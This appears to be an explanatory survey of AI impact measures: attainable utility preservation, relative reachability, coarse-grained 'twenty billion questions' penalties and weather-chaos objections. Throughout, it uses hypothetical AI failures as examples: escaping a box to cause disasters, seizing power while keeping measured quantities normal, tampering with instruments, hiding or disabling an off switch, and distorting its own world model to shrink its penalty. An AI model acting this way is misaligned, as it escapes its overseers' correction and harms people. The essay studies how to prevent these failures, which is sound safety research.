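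Shah expected a safe and neutral measure to leave an agent with little or nothing useful to do. Turner thought such an agent could still do small useful things, and that an ontology might let it do large ones. So they disagreed about how far a description of the world can replace information about values. This is hard to settle partly because an ontology can itself contain information about values, as the simulated room with a vase and no air currents does.

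Turner made the suggestion to a researcher, who doubted it and gave the example of a self-driving car. Its designers might consider a crash tragic but acceptable, and a deliberate attempt to hide it unacceptable. The researcher saw no way to separate acceptable failures from unacceptable ones without inferring human values. Turner replied that people should be more careful about saying a problem requires information about values, since there may be another way to get the same behaviour. He thought that building an AI that does only small things should not require fully specifying what people want.

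### Would a safe, neutral measure be worth having?

Turner challenged his critics to describe a terrible outcome with low objective impact. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied with a scenario in which the intended outcome also has a high impact. People want AI systems to help them negotiate agreements, improve institutions and build better AI. Christiano's default fear was that AI would make the world change faster and faster until people could no longer understand or steer it. He asked in what sense this outcome has a higher objective impact than the help people wanted.

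If the measure doesn't give blasting a higher impact than sawing, no $\lambda$ will make the agent prefer sawing. Suppose blasting the tree had an impact of 2, the same as sawing. Blasting would then score 2 points more than sawing at every $\lambda$, so the penalty could prevent blasting only by making the agent leave the tree where it was.

Turner's best answer was that a good measure would limit how much any one agent could change the world, and so slow the whole process down. Such a measure might also make it safe to build AI systems that only answer technical questions, which could then help researchers solve the rest of the problem. For this to work, the combined impact of many low-impact agents must not exceed the sum of their individual limits. Turner said a good measure would have this property, but did not show that his own did. He later listed Christiano's scenario among his reasons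 for pessimism, along with the worry that competitors would weaken the penalty or drop it.

The AI safety writer Wei Dai doubted that any measure could capture what counts as a negative side effect in the real world. Turner's measure aims only to prevent catastrophic side effects. In *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, Wei Dai pointed out that an AI made safe only in this sense might still do serious harm while doing an ordinary task, such as inventing a better widget. People could justify using it only for tasks that reduce the risk of a much larger disaster.

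Matthew Barnett's *four ways an impact measure could help alignment* (2019) offers a partial answer by arguing that nobody meant impact penalties to be a complete solution. Barnett imagines an AI that is still learning what people want. At first a heavy penalty restricts it to jobs like laundry and washing up, and its designers relax the penalty as it gathers evidence. This would let the AI do ordinary work from the start. But the plan depends on the AI eventually learning human values, and Barnett was not very optimistic about ambitious versions of value learning.

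In *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* (2019), Evan Hubinger objected that a penalty in the training objective may not restrain a model that comes out of training with an objective of its own. If the model does pursue the training objective, he thought the measure would have to capture nearly everything people care about to make that objective safe, and it would then add little.

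The second half of this objection is weaker than the first. A measure that only has to prevent catastrophes can leave out some of what people care about, just as the penalty for the fallen tree only needed a large enough gap between blasting and sawing. In response to the first half, Barnett suggested training only models whose objectives designers can inspect and applying the penalty to those objectives directly, but he found it hard to say exactly how this would work. Hubinger considered a similar idea, in which designers check a model's internal workings against an impact criterion, but thought it more promising to check whether the model would accept correction.

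Hubinger did see a use for the mathematics of impact, which was to test whether a method of planning serves some goals better than others. Turner's measure averages how much an action changes an agent's prospects across many goals. Hubinger proposed measuring the spread instead. If a method improves the results on three goals by 5 points each, the average gain is 5 and the standard deviation is 0. If the gains are 9, 3 and 3, the average is still 5, but the standard deviation is about 2.8, so the method favours one goal. Hubinger calls a method "value-neutral" if the spread is small, which doesn't mean that it can be computed without information about values. One commenter noted that the test would need adjusting for impossible goals. No method can increase the number of perpetual motion machines, so including that goal would make every method look biased.

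Turner came to share much of the pessimism about using impact measures to restrain very capable AI. He kept working on them because he thought the research was clarifying what impact and power are.

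## Describing the world coarsely

A designer can keep air molecules out of an impact measure by coarse-graining, which means describing the world only through large features, such as the temperature of a room or the population of a city. Two worlds that match on all the chosen features count as the same, however much their molecules differ. The designer still has to choose the features, because no description is inherently the right one. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed choosing so many features that no single choice would matter much.

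### Twenty billion questions

Armstrong had sketched the idea in an earlier post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, as "twenty (million) questions". The paper raised the number to twenty billion.

The designer starts with a huge list of things to measure. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The list has to leave out anything too closely tied to the AI. The AI's own electricity use would show whether the AI was on, but the electricity use of the whole county can stay if the AI's share is too small to notice.

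The designer then divides each quantity into ranges and groups together all possible worlds whose values fall in the same ranges. The grouping is necessary because a full description of a world includes whether the AI ever ran, so no fully described world is possible both with the AI on and with it off. Without groups, the two cases would have no outcomes in common to compare.

Finally, the AI estimates how likely each group is if the start signal arrives ($X$) and if it doesn't ($\neg X$). The penalty is the largest gap between the two estimates:

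$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|$$

Here $V_w$ is the full list of answers in world $w$. The AI works only with its own estimates of these answers, so nobody has to take billions of measurements.

A coarse description of the world could be a list of two questions, whether the air pressure in Dhaka is above average and whether the stock index rose. With the AI off, the answer to each is equally likely to be yes or no.

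| Group | AI off | AI makes a few paper clips | AI takes over the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| High pressure, index up | 25% | 25.5% | 45% |
| Low pressure, index up | 25% | 25.5% | 45% |
| High pressure, index down | 25% | 24.5% | 5% |
| Low pressure, index down | 25% | 24.5% | 5% |
| Largest gap ($R$) | | 0.005 | 0.20 |

The formula works well here, but it can go wrong with a longer list. Suppose there are 20 yes/no questions. Ten have settled answers, such as whether anyone lives in Dhaka, and ten are coin flips. With the AI off, the flips produce 1,024 equally likely groups. An AI that reverses all ten settled answers replaces these with 1,024 other groups, also equally likely, so the largest gap is 1/1,024. An AI that rigs only two of the coin flips leaves 256 groups, each with probability 1/256, so the largest gap is 3/1,024. The penalty for rigging two coin flips is therefore three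 times the penalty for emptying Dhaka and making nine other changes of that kind.

Armstrong and Levinstein allow that softer versions of the formula could work, and the earlier post adds up the gaps over all groups. Half of that sum ranges from 0 to 1, and it ranks the ten reversed answers (1) above the two rigged flips (0.75), as it should. But a sum can be too sensitive. Suppose a harmless AI raises the chance of "yes" from 50% to 50.01% on each of twenty billion independent questions. The expected number of yeses rises by 2 million, while chance alone usually moves the actual number by only about 70,000. The likely totals with the AI on and with it off then hardly overlap, so the harmless AI gets nearly the maximum penalty.

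A designer could avoid both faults by counting the questions whose answers become more or less likely by, say, ten percentage points. The count is ten for the reversed answers, two for the rigged flips and zero for the harmless AI. Armstrong and Levinstein similarly picture the list as a box with many walls that the AI has to stay inside.

### Why the number of questions might be enough

Armstrong and Levinstein argue that an AI cannot gain great power without disturbing something on a broad and varied list, even though they don't think an item such as the brightness of the South Pole matters much in itself. Each extra question multiplies the number of groups, which soon exceeds the number of particles in the reachable universe. An AI looking for a harmful plan with a low penalty has to satisfy all the questions at once, so the search should quickly get harder as the list grows.

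For the same reason, the questions don't need exact definitions. The closing figures of the stock exchange can be defined as the signal on a particular wire. In a world with no stock exchange, the wire might carry noise, but the AI can still compare how likely that noise is in the two cases. Naiff and Goel add that a feature nobody cares about can stand in for one that people do care about. If the Moon disappeared, many other things would change too, so a question about the Moon is useful even if nobody cares about the Moon itself.

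This argument concerns AI systems that seize power, and it offers little protection for a vase. Twenty billion questions is only about two and a half for each person alive, so the list would probably not include a question about any particular vase.

This approach can also fail if the AI is extremely powerful. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that such an AI could take control of the world and then set every quantity on the list to its expected value. They want the penalty to stop the AI before it takes control. The earlier post describes an AI that takes over the cosmos while keeping national incomes and the number of cat pictures people view each minute about the same, or that tampers with the instruments that measure them. Armstrong hoped that with enough varied questions, and a limit on how much reward the task could bring, the AI would decide that such a plan wasn't worth the risk.

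Choosing the questions on the list takes some knowledge of people but very little knowledge of what they want, so the list is nearly value-neutral. If a designer drew questions at random from all physical quantities, nearly all of them would be about individual particles, whereas Armstrong and Levinstein's examples are about things on a scale that people notice and record.

### The orbit objection

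A measure built from large features can still give planets more weight than people, as in the example of the AI that shifts the planets' orbits by pushing the Earth slightly. Naiff and Goel credit the argument to a 2021 post by Armstrong, one of the two people who had proposed the twenty billion questions.

The objection does not apply directly to the twenty billion questions, because that penalty compares probabilities, not masses, so a question about Jupiter can add no more to it than a question about Dhaka. But if the list includes questions about where each planet will be in a billion years, and the AI can predict that even its smallest action will change the answers, $R$ could reach its maximum for every action. The penalty would then no longer help the AI choose between actions.

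Probably no AI could make that prediction. Small errors in the positions of the inner planets grow by a factor of about 2.7 roughly every five million years, or by about $10^{87}$ in a billion years. An AI would therefore have to give the same estimate with the push as without it, so the push would add nothing to the penalty.

Some distant effects are predictable, though. If a space probe leaves the solar system a day later, it will be in a different place in ten thousand years, but almost nobody will mind. A designer can handle many such cases by counting only effects within the next century. That choice reflects what people care about, but it requires far less information than listing their values.

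### Butterfly effects

The weather magnifies small differences much faster than the solar system does. According to *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), the fastest-growing errors in a forecast double about every 1.5 to 2 days. At that rate, a small difference grows 30,000-fold to a million-fold in a month. It stops growing once the two versions of the weather differ as much as two unrelated days do. Because of this growth, known as the butterfly effect, almost anything an AI does will change next year's storms.

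Whether unpredictable effects ruin an impact measure depends on whether it compares histories or probabilities. Suppose a hurricane will hit one of 100 stretches of coast next year, each with a 1% chance, and nobody can predict which. The hurricane will almost certainly hit different places in a history where the AI ran and one where it didn't, so a measure that compares histories registers a large impact. But the chance for each stretch is 1% in both cases, so a measure that compares probabilities registers none. This is why *The mathematics of reduced impact* proposes that the AI estimate the two probabilities separately and then subtract, instead of estimating the difference between the two worlds directly.

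In the discussion below the post, Yudkowsky objected that a coarse-grained measure would still lead a powerful AI to spread nanotechnology over the world to cancel its own butterfly effects. He imagined an AI that only answers questions. Seeing its answer, "yes", makes someone sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI then breaks out of its box and destroys Florida itself, imitating the hurricane as closely as it can.

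Another commenter replied that the AI would have no idea that the sneeze had stopped a hurricane. In the commenter's model, a hurricane depends on many small events, and reversing any one of them reverses the outcome. Suppose there are 1,000 such events and the AI is 99% sure of each of the others. The sneeze then changes its estimate of the hurricane's probability by about two parts in a billion. But if the AI is 99.999% sure of each, the estimate changes by 98 percentage points. Comparing probabilities therefore avoids penalizing an effect only while the AI cannot predict it.

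Yudkowsky's objection needed only one predictable effect, on the weather or anything else. The AI might foresee that its answer will cause a researcher to break up with a partner, and then take drastic steps to reunite them. The other commenter answered this kind of worry by saying that the AI can always do nothing. If the task is worth at most 1 point, the AI will never accept a penalty above 1. The designer therefore needs a measure that gives worldwide nanotechnology a penalty of at least 1 and some useful action a penalty below the reward it earns. That would rule out the drastic steps, though the AI might then refuse to answer the question at all.

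Armstrong and Levinstein wanted to exempt some large effects from the penalty on principle. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. They argue that this shouldn't count as high impact because many small things could have swung such a close election.

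Daniel Filan was less sure, because an AI that is free to tip one close contest is free to tip many, and together these could have a large effect on the world. The disagreement matters most if the AI knows how the voter will react, because the formula then penalises the choice of breakfast, regardless of what Armstrong and Levinstein intended. Otherwise, Alice's chances are about the same after either breakfast, and the penalty is close to zero.

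### Filan's two weather cases

An AI could also use the chaos of the weather to hide deliberate harm. *low impact* describes an AI penalized by a measure that counts displaced air. Every action the AI takes already changes the weather as much as possible by that measure, so it gets no extra penalty for causing a hurricane on purpose. Filan turned this worry into two test cases for impact measures.

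In Chaotic Weather, an AI has to cool a data centre. It can do nothing, cool the building normally, or start an ice age, which would cool the building more efficiently. Normal cooling and the ice age disturb the air molecules equally, so a measure that tracks molecules gives them the same score. Coarse-graining solves this case easily, without requiring the designer to know that people dislike ice ages. Normal cooling leaves the average temperature of each region almost unchanged, while an ice age lowers it by several degrees.

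The Chaotic Hurricanes example is harder. The AI again has to cool a data centre, and anything it does will cause some hurricanes and prevent others, while the total stays about the same. If it cools the data centre normally, the new hurricanes hit empty land. It could instead send hurricanes over the industrial countries to stop those countries from emitting the greenhouse gases that make the data centre hard to cool. A measure that counts hurricanes worldwide gives both plans the same score.

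Suppose the list has a separate question for each country about whether a hurricane hits it. If the AI can't foresee where the hurricanes from normal cooling will land, every country's chance of a hurricane stays the same. If it aims hurricanes at a country that normally has a 10% chance of one, that country's chance rises to nearly 100%. Comparing these probabilities distinguishes the two plans, again without information about what people want.

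But the AI might foresee that normal cooling will send a hurricane to a certain empty island. The answer for the island then changes as much as the answer for an industrial country, and a measure based only on the largest change gives the two plans about the same penalty. Counting changed answers works better, because a hurricane over a city also changes answers about electricity, harvests and share prices. This relies on the list having many questions about what people do. If most of the questions were about wind speeds over empty land, the harmless plan could get the higher penalty. The choice of questions therefore acts as a set of weights, even when every question counts equally.

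### Steering a storm on purpose

Some researchers hope to steer hurricanes for people's benefit. In *Weather Jiu-Jitsu*, Huang, Liu and Lall (2026) propose using the atmosphere's sensitivity to small changes to divert disasters. They report tests on two very simple models of the atmosphere. They could control one with less than 0.03% of the system's total energy in typical runs, and the other with less than 2% for most of the simulation.

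In *Steering Tropical Cyclones Using Small Perturbations in an AI Weather Model*, Huang (2026) tests the idea on Hurricane Sandy, which killed 233 people and caused $65 billion in damage in 2012. Huang uses Aurora, an AI model that forecasts the weather from past records. He changes the temperature and humidity at chosen places at the start of a forecast, then measures how far the storm is from its original track seven days later.

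| Change to the starting weather | Shift in Sandy's track after seven days |
|---|---|
| Three Caribbean sites, chosen where nearby air currents separate fastest | 361 km |
| Three Caribbean sites chosen at random (average of five trials) | 98 km |
| Three sites in the Pacific, about 9,000 km from the storm | 508 to 579 km |
| The chosen Caribbean sites, with cloud seeding at nearly realistic strength | 9 km |

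A shift of 100 to 200 km often decides whether a storm strikes land, so careful targeting made a large difference in the model. But the changes were also large. At the chosen Caribbean sites, the experiment warmed the lowest layer of air it altered by 21 °C, over areas up to 600 km across. Huang describes the work as a theoretical study and notes that Aurora does not enforce the conservation laws of physics. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) also proposes the jiu-jitsu idea, but says that finding the best time, place and size for a nudge in a full model of the atmosphere is computationally impractical.

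These limits apply to present methods, and a much more capable AI might find better ones. But it would need a good forecast to steer a storm, and with a good forecast the probability comparison would show the effect of its action. Suppose an AI expects a storm to hit New York with a probability of 20%, and predicts that heating some air would raise this to 90%. The comparison would show a change of 70 percentage points. If the AI heated the same air without knowing what would follow, the comparison would show no change.

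Deliberate steering is therefore a serious objection to a measure that leaves out chaotic systems, but a weaker one to a measure that compares probabilities. The comparison still fails if the AI plans with a good forecast and calculates its penalty with a poor one. Naiff and Goel warn that an AI has a reason to cause this mismatch, since it could lower its penalty by changing its model of the world until it "believed" its impact was small. The comparison also penalises an AI as much for steering a storm away from New York as for steering one towards it.

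*Low impact* also raises the concern that counting only foreseeable effects might let an AI release poison as long as it didn't know who would get hurt. Suppose the poison will kill about ten people in a city of a million. Each person's chance of dying rises by only 0.001 percentage points, which a threshold of ten points would ignore. Measuring the city's total deaths hardly helps, because the total varies by about a hundred from year to year. But a question about deaths from this particular poison would detect the effect, since the answer is usually zero. Not knowing who will die therefore lets the AI avoid the penalty only if the list leaves out that question.

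### Would an AI ignore the same things as people?

A designer might not need a list if a capable AI already described the world in roughly the terms people use. *The mathematics of reduced impact* gives a reason to expect some overlap. No AI can keep track of every particle, so it has to summarise. If someone is about to remove the partition between two equal containers of gas, an AI can predict the result from the average pressure, without tracking the pressure in each container. Its summary then shows which facts are important for prediction.

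Rohin Shah relied on a similar view when he doubted that an AI with natural concepts would take a hatred of yellow lamps seriously. He agreed that no rule could work for every imaginable set of goals, but pointed out that the same is true of many problems that people solve well enough in practice. Programming-language researchers, for example, face similar impossibility results and still do reasonably well in most cases.

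Armstrong replied that he used artificial counterexamples because the proposals were formal, and a formal definition has to deal with every case it covers. He also thought Shah had conceded the main point, because if some goals are unreasonable, somebody has to define "reasonable", at least in part. Shah answered that people could reason about this informally and still be justifiably confident of a good outcome, though not confident enough to put the chance of failure below one in a billion.

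So the dispute is partly about how much certainty designers need. If an AI could end civilisation, even a small chance that its concepts differ from ours in some important way is a good reason to want more than Shah's informal confidence. But Armstrong's argument doesn't show that such a difference is likely.

Armstrong and Levinstein had met the same difficulty. They wanted an AI to learn what "low impact" means in one situation and apply it in another. One concept that would fit everything the AI had learned is "nothing happens if the signal is blocked, and a nuclear war starts if it arrives". They found no easy rule for excluding such concepts, even though this one looks artificial. They compared it to "grue", a colour invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A thing is grue if it is examined before a certain date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every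 green emerald examined before that date therefore fits "grue" as well as it fits "green".

A learning system may still prefer "green", and researchers can test this by training two models separately, showing both the same thousand pictures, and checking whether both treat the same pictures as similar. If models with different designs and training data kept agreeing with one another and with people, this would support Shah. It would suggest that the world itself favours some ways of dividing it up, even though logic does not.

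Agreement between today's models would not show that an AI can find the right description without information about people, because most of these models learn from text and photographs that people made. People photograph vases far more often than draughts, so two models could agree about vases because both had learned what people pay attention to. A designer might still be happy to use concepts that came from people in this way.

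Agreement on concepts would not determine how to weight them. Two models could both have the concepts "vase" and "carpet tile" without specifying how many scuffed tiles are as bad as one broken vase. A capable AI could also have every human concept along with millions of others, and a measure that counted them all equally might depend mostly on things nobody cares about.

Aurora describes the atmosphere by wind, temperature, humidity and the height of pressure levels, at 13 levels over a grid with points about 28 km apart at the equator. These come to about 67 million numbers, far fewer than twenty billion, and they are enough to forecast a storm's track. The description leaves out individual molecules, as a designer would want, but it also leaves out vases, houses and people. A system can work out which details it doesn't need for prediction only after somebody has decided what it should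 predict.

### Details that people cannot perceive

Victoria Krakovna suggested that limited perception might solve part of the problem. If an agent can't see air molecules, states that differ only in the positions of those molecules look the same to it, as they do to people. A designer could coarse-grain the world this way by choosing the agent's sensors, without a list of questions or a theory of natural concepts.

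But Krakovna also pointed out that people care about some things they can't easily perceive, such as a poisonous gas. Carbon monoxide has no colour or smell, and a concentration of less than half a percent can kill within an hour. An agent with human senses could not tell a safe room from a deadly one until somebody collapsed. She therefore did not want to limit the agent's perception to the human level, and she thought filtering out the irrelevant details automatically would be difficult.

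A designer can give the agent a carbon monoxide sensor, but only because people already know that the gas is dangerous. A long list might still help with a poison that nobody has identified yet, if it includes questions about illness and death and the agent can predict those effects. Much of the harm from a slow poison such as lead may come years after the agent has finished its task.

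## Measuring what the agent can still do

Some researchers stopped trying to list the world's features and instead measured abilities. In their view, a change is large if it greatly affects what an agent can still achieve, whatever the world is made of. A draught that moves $10^{27}$ air molecules is a small change by this measure, because people can still do everything they could do before. Smashing a vase is a larger change because the vase can no longer hold flowers.

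The idea also suits designers who are unsure of the right goal. On AXRP, Turner described how an agent that keeps its ability to do many different things can still turn out well even if it doesn't know what goal people really want. His doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), treats design as a series of rounds in which people give an agent a reward function, see what goes wrong and correct the function. A correction comes too late if the agent has already wrecked the factory's equipment, but an agent that stays able to pursue many goals will probably be able to pursue the corrected one.

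### Relative reachability

The simplest measure of this kind checks whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues show that this is too crude, because after any irreversible change the agent can't get back, however much more damage it does. The penalty is therefore the same for one broken vase as for a hundred, and an agent that has broken one can break the other ninety-nine without further penalty.

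Their alternative, relative reachability, looks at every state the agent might want to reach. Let $R(x; y)$ be the probability that an agent starting in state $x$ eventually gets to state $y$ if it tries as hard as it can. (Another version of $R$ also falls as the journey gets longer.) The measure is

$$d_{RR}(s_t, b_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(b_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\ 0\big)$$

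Here $s_t$ is the current state, $b_t$ is the baseline, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all possible states and $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of them. For each state $s$, the formula takes the chance of reaching it from the baseline and subtracts the chance of reaching it from the current state. The "max" turns any gain into zero, so only losses count. The result is the average loss of reachability, which lies between 0 and 1.

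In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test worlds, a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can push the box sideways or push it down into a corner, where it will stay for good. The sideways push isn't strictly reversible either, because after pushing the box back, the agent is standing on the other side of it. The crude reversibility measure therefore gives both pushes the maximum penalty. Relative reachability penalizes the corner push more, because the agent can then no longer reach any state where the box is somewhere else.

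Relative reachability is also not affected by the re-description argument about the staircase light. Renaming the states one-to-one doesn't change their number or their reachability, so the penalty stays the same. In the staircase example, the penalty is zero for all three outcomes because anyone can flip the switches back. But the designer still has to decide which differences make two states distinct.

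### Attainable utility preservation

Turner's measure, attainable utility preservation, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards, which are reward functions the agent is not asked to pursue. The penalty adds up how much an action changes the agent's prospects on each of them:

$$\text{Penalty}(s, a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big| Q_{R_i}(s, a) - Q_{R_i}(s, \varnothing) \big|$$

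In this formula, $s$ is the current state, $a$ is the action, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing for one step, and $R_1, \dots, R_n$ are the auxiliary rewards. $Q_{R_i}(s, a)$ is an attainable utility, the total reward the agent could expect on $R_i$ if it took action $a$ now and then did its best on $R_i$. The agent only estimates these values and does not pursue the auxiliary goals.

The thesis divides this penalty by a scale, which is the sum of the agent's attainable utilities if it does nothing, and subtracts $\lambda$ times the result from the task reward:

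$$\text{score} = \text{task reward} - \lambda \times \frac{\text{Penalty}}{\text{Scale}}$$

Dividing by the scale means that a designer who doubles every auxiliary reward doesn't double the penalty.

*Towards a New Impact Measure* gives a small example in which an agent stands near a bucket of paint and a closet with a one-way door. There are four auxiliary goals, each scored 1 or 0: the floor is painted, the floor is unpainted, the agent is in the closet, and the agent is outside it. Knocking over the bucket paints the floor, so the agent loses only the ability to keep it unpainted, and the average change is 1/4. If the agent enters the closet, it can no longer paint the floor or be outside, so the average change is 1/2. The penalty is the average change divided by a unit of impact, set here at 1/2, which gives penalties of 1/2 for painting and 1 for entering the closet. If the agent's task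 is to paint the floor, for 1 point, painting scores 1/2 after the penalty and entering the closet scores −1, so the agent paints the floor and then stays where it is.

Unlike relative reachability, Turner's measure penalises gains in ability as well as losses. It does so even though getting better at the right goal is unobjectionable, because people must also remain able to correct the agent. If people are about to switch the agent off, doing nothing would leave it unable to achieve anything, while hiding would preserve all its abilities. Hiding is therefore a gain relative to doing nothing, and a measure that counted only losses would not penalise it.

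One commenter on the post thought this might severely limit the agent. In the relevant test world, a button switches the agent off unless the agent disables the button first. The button could represent a supervisor's instruction, which the agent should respect, or an obstacle, which it should remove. The agent's abilities change in the same way in both cases, so the penalty is the same. To behave well in both, the agent would need to know where the button came from.

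Both measures need an adjustment to catch delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, a stepwise baseline includes the broken vase too. Krakovna and colleagues therefore project both worlds forward with the agent doing nothing, and compare its abilities at every later step. Turner's original version compares them at the end of the agent's plan.

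### One formula for both

Krakovna and colleagues point out that the two measures have the same form:

$$d(s_t, b_t) = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(b_t) - V_x(s_t)\big)$$

| Symbol | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | A state the agent might reach | An auxiliary reward |
| $V_x$ | Chance of reaching that state | Highest expected score on that reward |
| $w_x$ | 1 divided by the number of states | 1 divided by the number of rewards |
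| $f$ | Counts losses only | Counts losses and gains |

The first measure, reachability, is roughly a special case of the second. A designer can recover it by writing one auxiliary reward for each state, worth 1 for reaching that state and 0 otherwise, as long as the agent can't collect the same state's reward more than once.

The formula also closely resembles the one that compares two worlds variable by variable. It uses abilities in place of variables such as room temperature, but the designer still chooses which abilities to include and how much weight to give each, and giving them all equal weight is also a choice.

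### Why Turner thought representation would stop mattering

Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2019), argued in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* that people don't judge impact by how much the world has changed. Turner predicted that a $20,000 bonus would feel as important to you if you had no idea what anything is made of as it would with your usual knowledge of the world. Jumbling up stars that nobody can ever reach would change the world enormously, but nobody would have reason to care.

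This convincingly explains why things matter to somebody. But the example changes only the person's picture of the world, not their goals, so the bonus feels the same because it still buys the same things. A value-neutral measure isn't based on any such person's goals, so the goals it uses have to come from somewhere else.

In the comments, riceissa argued that an AI would need a detailed understanding of human values, and of the concepts people use, to work out its impact in this sense. Turner replied that the theory so far described why people find things impactful and was not a proposal for what to build. Matthew Barnett added that slightly wrong goals might do little harm in the penalty even if they would be catastrophic as the agent's main objective, so designers would not need to fully solve the problem of teaching values.

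Another commenter, johnswentworth, doubted that goals can be separated from a description of the world. Some people believe in ghosts and want them to be happy. An AI could satisfy a measure that preserves what these people think they can achieve by deceiving them, but a measure that preserves what they can really achieve requires someone to define what making a ghost happy would mean. Turner agreed that the formulas were not good enough to use as an explicit objective, and gave a worse case. An AI might distract a driver who is heading for a cliff, because noticing the cliff would lower the driver's estimate of what they can achieve.

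*Towards a New Impact Measure* avoids these difficulties by measuring the agent's own abilities as a stand-in for people's, so no one has to find out what people want or believe. However, such a measure can miss power that passes to another system.

### Every computable goal, weighted by simplicity

To avoid picking the goals by hand, Turner's original proposal includes every goal that a computer program could score. Leaving out the details of timing, the penalty is

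$$\text{Penalty} = \sum_{u \in \mathcal{U}} 2^{-\ell(u)} \big| Q_u(\text{do nothing}) - Q_u(\text{act}) \big|$$

Each goal $u$ in the set $\mathcal{U}$ assigns a score from 0 to 1 to a history of the agent's actions and observations, and assigns 0 if the agent is off. The term $\ell(u)$ is the length in bits of a program that computes $u$. A goal with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. Because the scores depend only on the agent's actions and observations, the designer doesn't have to specify which objects the world contains, such as vases or atoms.

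Simplicity is a neutral way to set weights, but we have no reason to expect those weights to match what people care about. A short program can check whether the first pixel of the camera image is dark, but checking whether a vase is intact requires a program that can recognise the vase from any angle, which might take thousands of bits. If the vase program is 1,000 bits longer, the pixel counts about $10^{301}$ times as much as the vase.

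The weights also depend on the programming language. A language with a built-in command for recognising vases would give goals about vases shorter programs and therefore larger weights. By a standard theorem, switching between two general-purpose languages changes the length of the shortest program for any goal by at most a fixed number of bits. But if that number is 100, a goal's weight can change by a factor of $2^{100}$. Choosing a language therefore means choosing weights, much as choosing units did for a measure of physical changes.

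Turner accepted that most of the weight would go to goals people don't care about. He expected the penalty to work anyway, because nearly all goals draw on the same resources. An agent with more energy, more computing power and no risk of being switched off can do better at almost anything, including keeping a pixel dark. In his view, the penalty would reflect this "common currency of power" whichever goals it used. He suggested that for advanced agents even a random set of goals would work.

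He was less ambitious about near-term agents, which he thought would need auxiliary goals that relate directly to the things around them. On a factory floor, for example, goals related to cleaning the floor and stacking pallets might be enough to make an agent move carefully. The designer still has to know that people clean floors and stack pallets in factories, even without having to list good and bad effects.

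### A paperclip as the unit of impact

A raw penalty of 0.003 means little by itself, so Turner defined a unit. The designers build a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip when the agent sends a signal. The agent works out the penalty for sending the signal, and this number becomes the unit of impact. The designers then set a budget of $N$ units, and the agent's score for a plan becomes

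$$u'_A = u_A - \sum_{k} \frac{\text{Penalty}(a_k)}{N \cdot \text{ImpactUnit}}$$

where $u_A$ is the task score, between 0 and 1, and the sum runs over the actions $a_k$ in the plan. A plan that uses more than the whole budget scores below zero, which is worse than doing nothing, so the agent won't choose it. If the paperclip has a penalty of 0.001 and $N$ is 20, the agent will never accept a total penalty above 0.02.

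The paperclip might have a large effect in some circumstances, which would make the unit too large and the penalties too small. Turner suggested taking the smallest non-zero penalty among 50 similar actions. Shah replied that this would make it much more likely that the agent couldn't do anything, because a smaller unit increases the penalty for every other action.

The unit makes the budget easier to interpret but doesn't determine how large it should be. Turner proposed starting with a small $N$ and raising it slowly, much as designers lower $\lambda$. He conceded that nobody would know which new plans a budget of $N + 1$ allowed until they tried it, and that impatient people might keep raising the budget. He saw no reliable way to find the lowest useful and safe level automatically without relying on human values, so on his account people have to judge how much impact to allow.

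### No free attainable utility

Turner supported the measure with a theorem he called "no free attainable utility". Take an agent with goal $u_A$, and an action $a$ that changes how well it can expect to do on that goal, compared with doing nothing. The theorem states that the action must also change its prospects on some other computable goal:

$$Q_{u_A}(a) \neq Q_{u_A}(\varnothing) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{there is some } u \neq u_A \text{ with } Q_u(a) \neq Q_u(\varnothing)$$

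Turner's proof starts from an action that improves the agent's prospects on its own goal. The action must raise the probability of some observation that scores highly under that goal. This also improves the agent's prospects on any other goal under which the same observation scores highly, and at least one such goal exists among the computable ones. The argument for an action that worsens the agent's prospects is similar. If the theorem holds, an agent cannot advance its goal without affecting the penalty.

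A commenter on the post found a gap in this proof. An action can make both a good observation and a bad one more likely, so the other goal might not benefit overall. The commenter offered a simpler proof. Let $u$ be 1 for every history that begins with action $a$ and 0 for every history that begins with doing nothing. How well the agent can do on $u$ depends on whether it takes $a$ or does nothing, so $a$ has an impact.

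The theorem still holds after the repair, but it is less informative. The new proof shows that every action other than doing nothing has some impact, whether or not the action helps the agent or affects anything outside it. Shah read even the original theorem as showing that the penalty biases the agent towards inaction, not that it measures impact. Turner thought the original theorem did suggest a universal measure, because no complete plan could advance the agent's goal without affecting anything else.

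Neither reading shows how large the penalties are, and an agent that is both safe and useful needs large penalties for disasters and small ones for ordinary work. Goals that simply reward or punish acting add a penalty to every action. Turner expected the unit of impact to correct for this, since making the paperclip incurs the added penalty too. That works if the added penalty is small. Suppose the paperclip has a real impact of 0.001 and seizing a power station has one of 0.05. Without the added penalty, the seizure counts as 50 paperclips, and a budget of 10 rules it out. If every action gets an added penalty of 0.1, the total is 0.101 for the paperclip and 0.15 for the seizure. The seizure then counts as about one and a half paperclips, so the budget allows it. The same added penalty uses up the budget after about ten actions, even harmless ones.

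The theorem also requires the full set of computable goals. Shah described an infinite set for which it fails. Each goal in this set rewards intact vases and flowerpots, in different proportions, and gives a score of zero if both are broken. In a world where the vases and flowerpots are broken beyond repair, no action changes how well the agent can achieve any of these goals, so no action incurs a penalty. Turner agreed, but expected the result to hold in practice for many finite sets, because most goals depend on power.

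### One vase and three dust marks

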